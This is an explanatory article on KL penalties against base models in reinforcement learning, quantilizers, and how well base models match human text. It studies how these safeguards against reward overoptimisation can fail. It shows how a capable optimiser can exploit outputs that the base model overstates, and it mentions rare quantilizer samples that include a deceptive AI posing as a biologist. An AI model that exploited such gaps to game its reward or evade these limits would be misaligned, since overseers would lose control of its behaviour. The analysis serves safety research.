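# Base models as stand-ins for human behaviour in KL-regularised training

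## What does a KL penalty against a base model measure?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next, and repeated sampling from those probabilities produces a text. Developers build such models in stages. They first train a network on a very large collection of text, the corpus, solely to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question. Developers then usually train the base model to imitate example answers, which produces a supervised model. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, some procedure scores them, and training shifts probability towards the outputs that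 scored well.

The score can come from a reward model, which is a network fitted to people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check such as running unit tests on code. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds. Either score is usually a proxy reward, an approximation of what the designers want, and a model that maximises it hard enough tends to find outputs that score well without being what the designers want. A common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the model in training, called the policy, moves away from it. The reference model can be the base model, but it is more often a supervised model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and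 the reference model.

A small KL divergence from a base model does not mathematically imply that the policy still behaves roughly as people do. The inference is natural because base models learn largely from text that people wrote.

### The divergence

For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence D(p||q) is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

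Suppose a reference model completes the phrase "she ordered a cup of" with "coffee" 90% of the time and "tea" 10% of the time, and a policy picks each word half the time. Then

D(policy||reference) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

With the two distributions swapped, the result is 0.37 nats. The order matters more when a probability is at or near zero. If the reference gives "tea" a one-in-a-thousand chance, the policy's divergence from it rises to about 2.8 nats, and would grow without limit as that chance shrank further, while the swapped divergence stays below 0.7. If the policy instead always writes "coffee", its divergence from the original 90/10 reference is 0.11 nats, but the swapped divergence is infinite because the policy never writes "tea", which the reference writes a tenth of the time.

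The usual penalty limits D(π||reference), where π is the policy. Machine-learning papers call this the reverse KL. It is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under the reference, but it can stay small when the policy drops much of what the reference would have written. A policy can therefore stay within a few nats of its reference and still be far less varied.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain D(π||reference) by describing an observer who sees an output and doesn't know whether the policy or the reference produced it. If the policy did, D(π||reference) is the expected amount of evidence the output gives the observer for that, measured in log-odds.

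A model's probability for a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. The divergence over the sequence is the expected sum of the divergences between the two next-token distributions at each position. An average of 0.01 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in a sentence, adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. The expectation is over texts generated by the policy, so the penalty compares the two models in the contexts the policy produces, including ones that never occurred in the corpus. Training code normally estimates the divergence from samples. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, for each token the policy produces, the code subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's and multiplies the difference by a coefficient β. This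 difference can be negative for a single token, although its expected value cannot.

### The objective and its optimum

Training with the penalty maximises

(average reward under π) − β · D(π||reference).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. For a prompt x and an output y with reward r(x, y), the policy that maximises this expression is

π*(y|x) = reference(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

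where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives in a few lines, solves the formula for the reward and puts the result back into the objective. The reference cancels, and what remains is β · log Z(x) − β · D(π||π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

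In the coffee example, suppose "tea" earns a reward of 1 and "coffee" earns 0. At β = 1 the optimal policy writes "tea" 23% of the time, up from 10%. This rises to 45% at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. So the penalty sets how much reward it takes to move the policy a given distance from the reference, but it doesn't fix how far the policy moves. A large enough reward can move it any distance that the reference makes possible. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes two limits: the optimum gives no probability to anything the reference could never produce, and with rewards of 0 or 1 no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.5 that maximum is about 7.4 times. The first limit matters little for language models, which give nearly every token sequence some probability, however small.

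When two outputs earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities exactly as they were in the reference model. If the reference makes one of them ten times too common relative to the other, by human standards, the optimal policy does too. Human behaviour affects the optimal policy only through the reference, and through the reward if people helped shape it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They also give a reason for the penalty that applies even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. They call this distribution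 collapse, and it is undesirable because a language model should be able to produce varied text.

### What its inventors wanted from it

The penalty came into sequence models from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent network that predicted the next note of a melody, but its melodies lacked direction. They added rewards for following rules of music theory and penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the original network, which they called a "prior policy". They combined rewards with a learned prior because hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted", data alone can carry biases, and plain reinforcement learning overwrites what the network has learned. They also tried the method on strings that encode drug-like molecules. A simpler variant, which only added the prior's log-probability to the reward, had an optimal policy with no randomness.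 The full KL term also rewards entropy, or spread in the policy's choices.

Three years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. They listed several purposes for it, including acting as an entropy bonus and keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. When the model had to continue a passage of fiction in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the researchers "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality". That last purpose comes closest to making human-like text a goal. They adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence over continuations of 24 tokens, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful sentiment, or roughly 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token. This target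 works much like a divergence budget, an upper limit on how far the policy may move. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that researchers commonly compare training methods at a fixed distance of this kind.

In those experiments, however, the reference was a modified version of the model's best estimate of human prose. Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, then lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7 because this produced better samples. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In the coffee example, it would cut "tea" from 10% to about 4%. A policy with zero divergence from this reference would therefore produce less varied text than the model predicts human authors would write.

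In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues penalised divergence from a supervised model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. They wanted to deter collapse onto one kind of output and to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model had seen in training. They did not list resemblance to people as a purpose, and it would have been an odd aim, since they criticised imitation for also copying low-quality examples. Their labellers preferred the larger trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used a per-token penalty from the supervised model "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". In the main version, the team also added further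 next-token training on the original corpus to recover performance lost on standard language tasks. Unlike the KL penalty, which compares the policy with a model of text, this training uses the text directly.

Later accounts give similar reasons for the penalty. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, list stable optimisation, less forgetting, and exploration confined to plausible outputs. Not every training run uses the penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, that records the divergence but sets β, the penalty's weight, to zero.

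### Where the human reading comes in

Researchers began treating closeness to the model as closeness to the people whose text it was trained on almost as soon as the method appeared. Jaques and colleagues defined their penalty against a trained network, but they also described the policy as "staying close to the data distribution". A follow-up on dialogue, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), describes the penalised chatbots as producing "plausible language by staying close to the prior". People who chatted with the systems rated the penalised ones higher than the baselines, which gives the claim some support. But the ratings measured the quality of the conversation, not how closely the chatbots matched the frequencies with which people say things.

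In a comment on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety research, made the safety version of the argument: if people cannot give reliable feedback on hard questions, "staying close to existing data seems like a pretty important tool" against exploiting bad feedback. The commenter wanted to get a particular conditional distribution from a predictor of the data, which is reasonable to the extent that the predictor is accurate. Robotics has a plainer case. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) constrains the robot's divergence from a distribution that it models as a simple Gaussian and calls the "human reference policy", so "human" describes the Gaussian rather than the operator.

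None of these authors claims that the two are identical. The shorthand is harmless while the model fits the people well, and how well it fits is an empirical matter. Between a person and a policy there are four steps:

people → corpus → base model → reference model → policy

The compilers of a corpus select from what people have written, and may add text that no person wrote. Pretraining then fits the base model b to the corpus by raising the average log-probability of its text, which reduces D(corpus||b). To the extent that the corpus represents human behaviour, h, this also reduces the forward KL, D(h||b). Fine-tuning or a change of temperature turns the base model into the reference. The penalty measures only the policy's divergence from this reference, using the reverse KL, D(policy||reference). Cohen and colleagues distinguish a "trusted policy", such as that of a group of humans, from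 a base model that predicts it, and they warn that a small divergence from the base model does not guarantee a small divergence from the trusted policy.

### Which human distribution?

Another difficulty is that D(π||h) is undefined until someone defines h, the distribution of what a specified group of people would write or do in a given context.

The group of people whose writing a model learns to predict differs between training stages. For a base model, it is roughly everyone whose writing is in the corpus. For the summarisation model, it was Reddit users whose posts had passed a quality filter. For InstructGPT's supervised model, it was a team of about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, who worked to written instructions. The paper acknowledges that these contractors were not the users who had sent the prompts and may have misread what those users wanted. A mixture of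 many authors is also unlike any one of them. Given an anonymous opening line, a perfect predictor spreads its probability over the continuations of everyone who might have written it, while any one of those people would choose from a much narrower range.

How often people write about an action also differs from how often they do it. Murder, for example, is far more common in fiction than in life. A policy that produced violent scenes as often as published fiction does would match human writing, but if the same probabilities governed the commands it sent to a machine, it would act far more violently than people do. Text records some actions directly, such as code and chess moves, but most of what people do appears in a corpus as someone's account of it.

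The context may be the hardest part to define. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, its labellers had to make up instruction-like prompts themselves, because such prompts "weren't often submitted to the regular GPT-3 models". Many of an assistant's prompts resemble questions that people answer for strangers in forums and at help desks, but others have no human counterpart. No person has been asked whether they mind their weights being deleted, or has had to choose the next step after four hundred automated tool calls in ten minutes. In such contexts, h has to be stipulated. It could be what a contractor would write under a company's guidelines, what an expert would write with a week to think, or what a passer-by would write on being handed the transcript. The same policy would have a different D(π||h) under each definition, but its measured divergence from the reference would not change.

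## Does staying close to the base model mean staying close to people?

Suppose we have chosen a human reference distribution h and use the base model b, without fine-tuning, as the reference model. The penalty then limits D(π||b), while the policy's distance from human behaviour is D(π||h). A short calculation gives the exact difference between them.

### The log-ratio gap

For any output, the ratio π/h equals π/b multiplied by b/h. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

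D(π||h) = D(π||b) + E_π[log(b/h)],

where E_π stands for an average over outputs drawn from the policy. The left side is the policy's divergence from people, and D(π||b) is what the penalty measures. The last term is the log-ratio gap. It depends on how badly the base model misjudges the outputs that the policy actually produces. An output that is ten times as likely under the base model as under h has a log-ratio of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. One that is ten times too rare has a log-ratio of −2.3.

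The gap can therefore have either sign. Suppose people give a certain answer 10% of the time, the base model gives it 1% of the time, and training raises it to 50%. Then D(π||b) is about 1.6 nats and D(π||h) only about 0.5, so the penalty overstates the distance from people by 1.1 nats. The dangerous case is a positive gap, where the penalty understates that distance because the policy favours outputs that the base model makes more likely than people do.

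Training code can compute one of the gap's two terms, log b, which is the base model's log-probability for each sampled output. The other term, log h, is the logarithm of the probability that people would have produced exactly that output in that context, and no one has a formula for it.

For two policies, though, the gap reduces to a single KL divergence, up to sign. If the policy is the base model, the gap is D(b||h). If the policy writes exactly as people do, D(π||h) is zero and the gap is −D(h||b). Pretraining reduces D(h||b), so it limits the size of the gap for a policy that already matches people. It does much less to limit the gap for a policy that has moved away from how people write.

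### What pretraining controls

The forward divergence D(h||b) is an average over human text, so an output that people never write has no weight in it, however likely the base model makes that output. Such an output raises the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from the outputs that people do write. If the base model puts a share s of its probability on things nobody writes and is otherwise perfect, D(h||b) is ln(1/(1 − s)), which is about 0.01 nats for a share of 1%.

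D(h||b) rises only slightly when the base model adds something people don't do, but far more when it leaves out something they do. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two outcomes, one of them rare. If the rare outcome is missing from the training data, the best-fitting model gives it probability zero, and the model's divergence from the true distribution is infinite. However, only the additions make the log-ratio gap positive.

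Pretraining provides some protection against outputs that people never produce. The total probability the base model gives them is at most 1 − exp(−D(h||b)), which is about one in ten thousand when the forward divergence D(h||b) is 0.0001 nats. But this divergence is for the whole output, and it usually grows with the output's length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the number of tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a thousand-token output has a divergence of 10 nats, and the bound then allows the base model to put up to 99.995% of its probability on text that no person would write.

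A base model can be constructed to score almost as well as an excellent model on human text while producing mostly noise, though real base models are nowhere near this bad. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a model that produces a sample from an excellent model 1% of the time and random noise 99% of the time. Its average log-likelihood on real data is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the excellent model. That loss would hardly show on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, where the scores of competing models can differ by thousands of nats. Over a thousand tokens of text, it is less than 0.005 nats per token. A policy that copied only the noise would have a divergence of 0.01 nats from this base model and an enormous divergence from people.

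Pretraining nevertheless tends to produce a closely related property, good coverage, which means that the model rarely misses what the data contain. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile, the probability that an output drawn from the data distribution h is at least N times as likely under h as under the model b. Lower values mean better coverage. They prove that repeated sampling needs good coverage to find good answers, and that next-token prediction tends to produce it even on long sequences where the divergence is large. In their graph-reasoning experiments, coverage at the end of training did not depend on sequence length.

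This helps explain why base models are good starting points for reinforcement learning. But coverage limits h/b on human outputs, while a reference for human behaviour must keep b/h small on the policy's outputs. The noisy mixture writes noise 99% of the time and still has perfect coverage for every N above 100, because it never makes a human output more than 100 times less likely than it is among people.

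### Why two small divergences don't add up

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If one town is 5 kilometres from a second, and the second is 5 kilometres from a third, then the first and third are at most 10 kilometres apart. The KL divergence does not obey this inequality. Cohen and colleagues state in a proposition that, for any ε > 0, D(π||b) and D(h||b) can both be at most ε while D(π||h) is infinite.

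One reply that people never give is enough for the proof. Let h give it probability zero and let b give it a small probability δ, with b otherwise proportional to h. Then D(h||b) = ln(1/(1 − δ)), which is below ε if δ is small enough. Now let the policy π be the base model itself, with no further training. Its divergence from the base model is zero, but D(π||h) is infinite because π sometimes gives a reply that has probability zero under h.

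KL divergence can be infinite even when behaviour differs only slightly. In that proof, the policy and the people differ only in a reply that the policy gives with probability δ, perhaps once in a million conversations. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is only δ. Unlike KL divergence, total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the policy and people is at most the sum of their distances from the base model. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is also never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. So if D(π||b) and D(h||b) are both 0.02 nats over a whole output, each distance from the base model is at most 0.1, and the probability of any event differs by at most 0.2 between the policy and people.

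Very small divergences therefore justify a modest version of the human reading, that the policy acts as people do most of the time. The result is of little use for judging rare events that would be disastrous, and of no use at the distances common in practice. Once either divergence reaches 2 nats, the bound on the difference in probability is 1 or more, and no two distributions can differ by more than 1. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policies 6 and 10 nats over 24 tokens.

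At such distances the gap can be large even when people do give the odd reply now and then. Let its probability be one in a billion under h, one in ten thousand under b and one half under π, and let all three agree on the relative frequencies of every other reply. The divergences are then

D(h||b) ≈ 0.0001 nats,

D(π||b) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/10⁻⁴) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.9 nats,

D(π||h) ≈ 0.5 · ln(0.5/10⁻⁹) + 0.5 · ln(0.5) ≈ 9.7 nats.

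The base model matches people almost perfectly by the forward divergence. The policy is less than 4 nats from the base model but nearly 10 from people. The difference of about 5.8 nats is the log-ratio gap, and almost all of it comes from the odd reply, which the policy gives half the time and which has a log-ratio of ln(10⁵), or 11.5. If h gave that reply probability zero, the forward divergence and the policy's divergence from the base model would barely change, but the policy's divergence from people would be infinite.

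Reversing the direction of the pretraining objective would not necessarily remove the gap. D(b||h), the reverse divergence of the base model from people, is also only about 0.001 nats in this example, so a developer who somehow trained the base model to minimise it instead could end up with exactly the same b. Both divergences average over distributions in which the odd reply is rare, whereas the gap is an average over a policy that gives that reply half the time.

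Whether training produces a policy like that depends on the reward. The optimal policy from the previous section multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β). When 1/β is zero, the gap is D(b||h). As the penalty weakens and 1/β rises, the gap changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and log(b/h) under the current policy. If the reward is statistically independent of the base model's errors, the covariance is zero and the gap stays at D(b||h). The gap grows when outputs that the base model makes too likely also tend to get high rewards. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser will find such outputs, at least when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of people.

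### What a divergence budget permits

The odd reply also shows how much a policy can do within a fixed limit on divergence. If an event has probability q under the base model, such as the reply being in French or containing a particular security flaw, then a policy that makes the event certain must diverge from the base model by at least ln(1/q).

To see why, consider what the base model would write if the event had already happened. This conditional distribution gives each output in the event its old probability divided by q, and gives everything else zero. For any policy that stays inside the event,

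D(π||b) = D(π||b given the event) + ln(1/q).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when the policy equals the conditional distribution. So the minimum is ln(1/q), which the policy reaches by sampling from the base model and discarding every output outside the event.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain if the base model produces it more than about once in 22,000 outputs (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Rarer events can still become common within the same budget, because raising an event's probability to one half requires less than half as many nats as making it certain.

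| Probability under the base model | Nats to make it certain | Nats to make it happen half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 9.7 |

These divergences don't depend on the length of the output. If the base model replies in French once in a thousand times, a policy that always replies in French can have a divergence of 6.9 nats whether the reply has twenty tokens or two thousand. Over two thousand tokens, that averages about 0.0035 nats per token. The divergence can be 6.9 nats even if each particular French reply is extremely unlikely under the base model, because it depends on the total probability of all French replies.

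The same behaviour can have a much larger KL divergence from people than from the base model. A policy that always gives the odd reply is ln(10⁴), or 9.2 nats, from the base model and ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, from h, so a 10-nat limit allows it only when measured from the base model. Even so, the last row of the table shows that a policy could give the odd reply about half the time while staying within 10 nats of h, so a 10-nat limit would not be strict even with a perfect human reference. The clearest advantage of such a reference concerns things people never do, because any finite limit measured from h keeps their probability at zero. If the base model gives them even a little probability, a policy can do them at a finite KL divergence.

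### A condition that restores the guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the base model never overstates the human probability by more than some factor M. Written out, the condition is

b(y) ≤ M · h(y) for every output y.

Then log(b/h) is at most ln M for every output, so its average over any policy's outputs is at most ln M too, and

D(π||h) ≤ D(π||b) + ln M.

With M = 10, the policy can be at most 2.3 nats further from people than the penalty indicates. This limit grows with the logarithm of M, so even M = 1,000 allows only 6.9 nats. The condition still holds if the base model gives human outputs far too little probability, which would make it a poor model of people but a stricter reference.

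No weaker condition gives a fixed allowance that covers every policy. If the base model overstates some output by a factor of M, a policy that always produces that output has a gap of exactly ln M. There is, however, an averaged version that charges the policy's measured divergence twice:

D(π||h) ≤ 2 · D(π||b) + ln E_b[b/h].

The average here is over the base model's outputs. The bound follows because D(π||h) − 2 · D(π||b) is the average over π of log(b²/(hπ)), and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. In the odd-reply example, the factor M is 100,000, so the pointwise bound on D(π||h) is 3.9 + 11.5 = 15.4 nats. The averaged bound is 10.2, close to the true 9.7. The base model can badly overstate an output's probability without much effect on this average if it seldom produces that output. However, a single output with a human probability of zero makes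 both bounds infinite.

The condition is also harder to meet for long texts. Suppose the base model never overstates the probability of any next token by more than 1%. If a policy kept choosing overstated tokens, the error could compound over a thousand tokens to a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which adds almost 10 nats. A base model this accurate at every token could still leave an allowance as large as the whole budget.

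### Quantilizers under an imperfect base

The quantilizer, another proposal for limiting optimisation, also depends on a trusted base distribution, and there the factor M has a direct interpretation in terms of harm. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in a 2016 workshop paper. An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score, whereas a quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability mass, and samples from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution can produce.

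MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, suggests that the base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer would then be a compromise between a human and a maximiser. If a bizarre action scores well because the proxy reward leaves something out, the quantilizer is still unlikely to choose it, since people hardly ever do.

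The guarantee holds because a q-quantilizer chooses no action with more than 1/q times its base probability, a cap that *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates as a lemma. So for any cost that is never negative, including one the designers failed to think of, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Sampling from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most ten, and sampling from the top 1% by at most a hundred. Taylor also proved that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any strategy that stays within this limit for every possible cost. If a strategy gave even one action more than 1/q times its base probability, a cost attached only to that action would break the limit.

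A quantilizer samples from the base distribution, restricted to the top fraction q by score. It resembles a policy that makes an event certain with the least possible divergence, and its KL divergence from the base is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for the top 1%. It limits how much any action's probability can rise relative to the base, while a KL budget limits only the average log probability ratio. At 10 nats, a KL-limited policy can raise an action's probability from one in a billion to about one half. A quantilizer with the same divergence can raise it to at most about one in 45,000.

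*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post about ways to interpolate between imitation and maximisation, connects KL regularisation and quantilizers through the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary KL divergence, and an infinite α gives a quantilizer. For finite α, a policy can give some actions much more probability than the base distribution does.

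These results measure cost against the base distribution. If that is a model of people with b ≤ M · h, the cap becomes

quantilizer's probability ≤ b/q ≤ (M/q) · h,

and the expected cost can be up to M/q times what people would incur. Suppose that the odd reply has the highest score and that the system samples from the top 1%. With a perfect model of people, it would give the reply at most once in ten million times, a hundred times the human rate. With the base model from the example it gives the reply once in a hundred times, which is ten million times the human rate. The cap of 1/q still holds exactly, but it applies to a starting rate that was already 100,000 times too high.

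A smaller q increases the potential benefit but can also amplify the base model's errors. If 1% of the base model's probability is on outputs that no person would produce, and those outputs score highest, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% produces them a tenth of the time, and one that keeps the top 1% produces them every time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar worry about using a language model trained on human text as the base. Asked for extraordinary biology research, such a model might produce the work of an unusually capable biologist, but the rarer the samples that the quantilizer selects, the more likely they are to include something non-human, such as the output of a deceptive AI playing a biologist. A commenter on the post expects the trade-off in choosing q to matter less than whether the training distribution was safe to begin with.

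The base model can also err in the other direction, by understating something people do well. A quantilizer's cap then restrains harmless behaviour and limits what it can achieve. The post on Rényi divergence describes a person and an AI that can both solve a Sudoku puzzle, though the AI cannot do it the way the person does. A model trained to imitate the person fills in the grid in a plausible style but rarely solves the puzzle. A quantilizer built on this model rarely solves it either, unless q is very small. Optimising with a finite α may solve it, but with little assurance that the method is human.

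Carey tested quantilizers built from human demonstrations on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from the true goal. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right when the aim was to finish quickly. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when the aim was to keep moving. The third was a pinball game in which players can gain points in an unwanted way by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Plain reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. The quantilizer that kept the top 1% also did much better than simple imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

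Taylor's guarantee requires an upper limit on how much the true goal can exceed the given reward, and only pinball met that requirement. The method did best on a task the guarantee didn't cover. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the intended policy, so the theorem did not strictly cover the systems he trained. The pinball data consisted of 380 recorded games, so the top 1% is about four games. The experiment can't separate the effects of errors in the model of human play from the effects of having so little data, but a language model used as a base would also make errors in modelling people.

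Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each of n decisions separately, a sequence of actions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. If the base model also overstates the probability of each human action by a factor of up to M, the sequence can be up to (M/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would be from people. With q = 0.1 and M = 2, a sequence of three actions can be 8,000 times as likely.

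### Why nobody knows M

Checking the condition b ≤ M · h would require a lower limit on the human probability of everything the base model might write. Chen and colleagues note that even the average divergence D(h||b) can't in general be estimated, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. Developers can use human text to estimate the cross-entropy, the average of log(1/b), which equals D(h||b) plus the unpredictability of the text. A loss of 2 nats per token might therefore come from a perfect model of very unpredictable writers or from a flawed model of more predictable ones. M is harder to estimate than an average because it depends on the single output where the ratio b/h is largest.

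Collecting more data from people is of limited help. To show that the base model overstates the odd reply by no more than a factor of ten, researchers would have to show that people give it at least once in 100,000 times. That would take several hundred thousand human replies in the same context, with a few odd ones among them. If people give the reply once in a billion times, no feasible sample is likely to contain it, and a sample without it is consistent with a human probability of zero and an infinite M. Even a successful test would cover only one reply to one prompt.

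M also depends on whose behaviour h describes. If h describes a broad population, it is above zero for many strange outputs, because someone might write them. If h describes one careful expert who would almost certainly give a particular answer, most of the other answers the base model gives some probability to are its own errors, and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% may be drawing from those errors. M can therefore be far larger for the expert than for the population, even though the base model's probabilities are the same.

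When a language model gives nearly every string some probability, the true M over all possible outputs may well be infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an imitator designed to understate any probability that can't be justified. For an ordinary base model, the available evidence comes from comparing its writing with people's, which can reveal typical errors but can't set an upper bound on the worst one.

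## How closely do base models match what people write?

Researchers have compared base models with people on whole replies, single words and texts of about a thousand tokens. The match ranges from near-perfect to poor, largely because researchers defined the human distribution h in different ways and examined different parts of it.

### Replies in conversation

Base models do best when they are tested on a large collection of short replies. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate the people who talk to chatbots. They took conversations from five English-language corpora, removed a human-written turn from each, and had each model write eight replies in its place. The models came from the open Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and each base model had a counterpart that its developer had trained further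 as an assistant.

They scored the replies with MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. An embedding model first turns every reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar content get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the human and model replies into bins, with roughly one bin for every ten conversations. Counting the replies in each bin gives two histograms, P for people and Q for the model.

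The KL divergence D(Q||P) is infinite whenever the model's text falls in a bin that contains no human text. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The divergence D(Q||R) is large when the model writes things that people rarely write, and D(P||R) is large when it misses things that people write. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c · D(Q||R)) and exp(−c · D(P||R)), where c is a fixed constant. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 when the histograms are identical.

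| Corpus | Conversations | MAUVE, base models | MAUVE, assistant versions | Extra surprise of base models' own replies (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 1,024 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.41 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| WildChat (chatbot users) | 1,024 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 0.87 | 0.37 to 0.92 |
| LMSYS-Chat (chatbot users) | 1,024 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.59 to 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| MultiWOZ (tourist information) | 807 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
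| DialOp (trip planning) | 306 | 0.46 to 0.64 | 0.08 to 0.49 | −0.43 to 0.29 |

On Reddit and the two chatbot corpora, five of the six base models in the full results scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the others on Reddit but scored only 0.86 and 0.82 on the chatbot corpora. The assistant versions scored lower in nearly every case, which matters because the reference model in reinforcement learning is usually fine-tuned. All five corpora are public, so the models may have been pretrained on some of the conversations, which would raise their scores.

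Base models did much worse on the two corpora in which people had a task to complete. Some of the drop may be noise, since these corpora had fewer replies and MAUVE sorted them into fewer bins, about 30 for DialOp. But the people in these conversations also had specific goals, such as booking a table for eight at a particular time, and would not have written a reply that ignored those goals, however plausible it was.

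The last column of the table comes from a different test. If a base model had the same distribution as people, it would assign the same average log-probability to human replies and its own. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity on this test. In their full results, though, the base models consistently assigned lower log-probability to their own replies to Reddit and chatbot conversations than to people's, by 0.2 to 0.9 nats per token. For example, a chatbot user asked whether the system was "chatgpt 4" and then wrote "What version are you". Mistral's base model instead followed the first question with "How can we make you the me?"

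The assistant versions mostly err in the other direction. Qwen2.5-14B's assistant version assigned its own Reddit replies about 2.5 nats per token more log-probability than people's, because it writes a narrow range of replies and gives little probability to the rest of what people write.

### What a MAUVE score leaves out

A high MAUVE score gives almost no information about rare replies. For example, people give the odd reply from the previous section once in a billion times, while the base model gives it once in ten thousand. A set of 1,024 model replies has about one chance in ten of containing it. Even if it did appear, the score would hardly change, because it would move a single bin by a tenth of a percentage point, and the clustering might well put it in a bin with ordinary replies.

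The mixture R also limits how much a clear error can count. Suppose a model put 1% of its replies in a bin that no person ever used. D(Q||P) would be infinite, but with an even mixture that bin would add only 0.007 nats to D(Q||R). MAUVE is therefore a stable measure of typical text but a poor guide to the largest value of b/h.

The score also doesn't measure whether a reply suits its conversation, because Kang and colleagues embedded only the replies. Shuffling the human replies among the conversations would change neither the histogram nor the score. A KL penalty, by contrast, compares two models' probabilities for a reply in a given context.

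In a separate analysis of MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues did take the order of turns into account. They labelled each turn with its function, such as giving information or making a request, and compared models' label sequences with people's on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Base models differed from people by 0.17 to 0.20 on single turns and by 0.33 to 0.35 on sequences of three. Random halves of the human data were closer to each other than any model was to people. The assistant versions of the two Qwen2.5 models were closer to people than their base models were, so further training does not always make behaviour less human by this measure.

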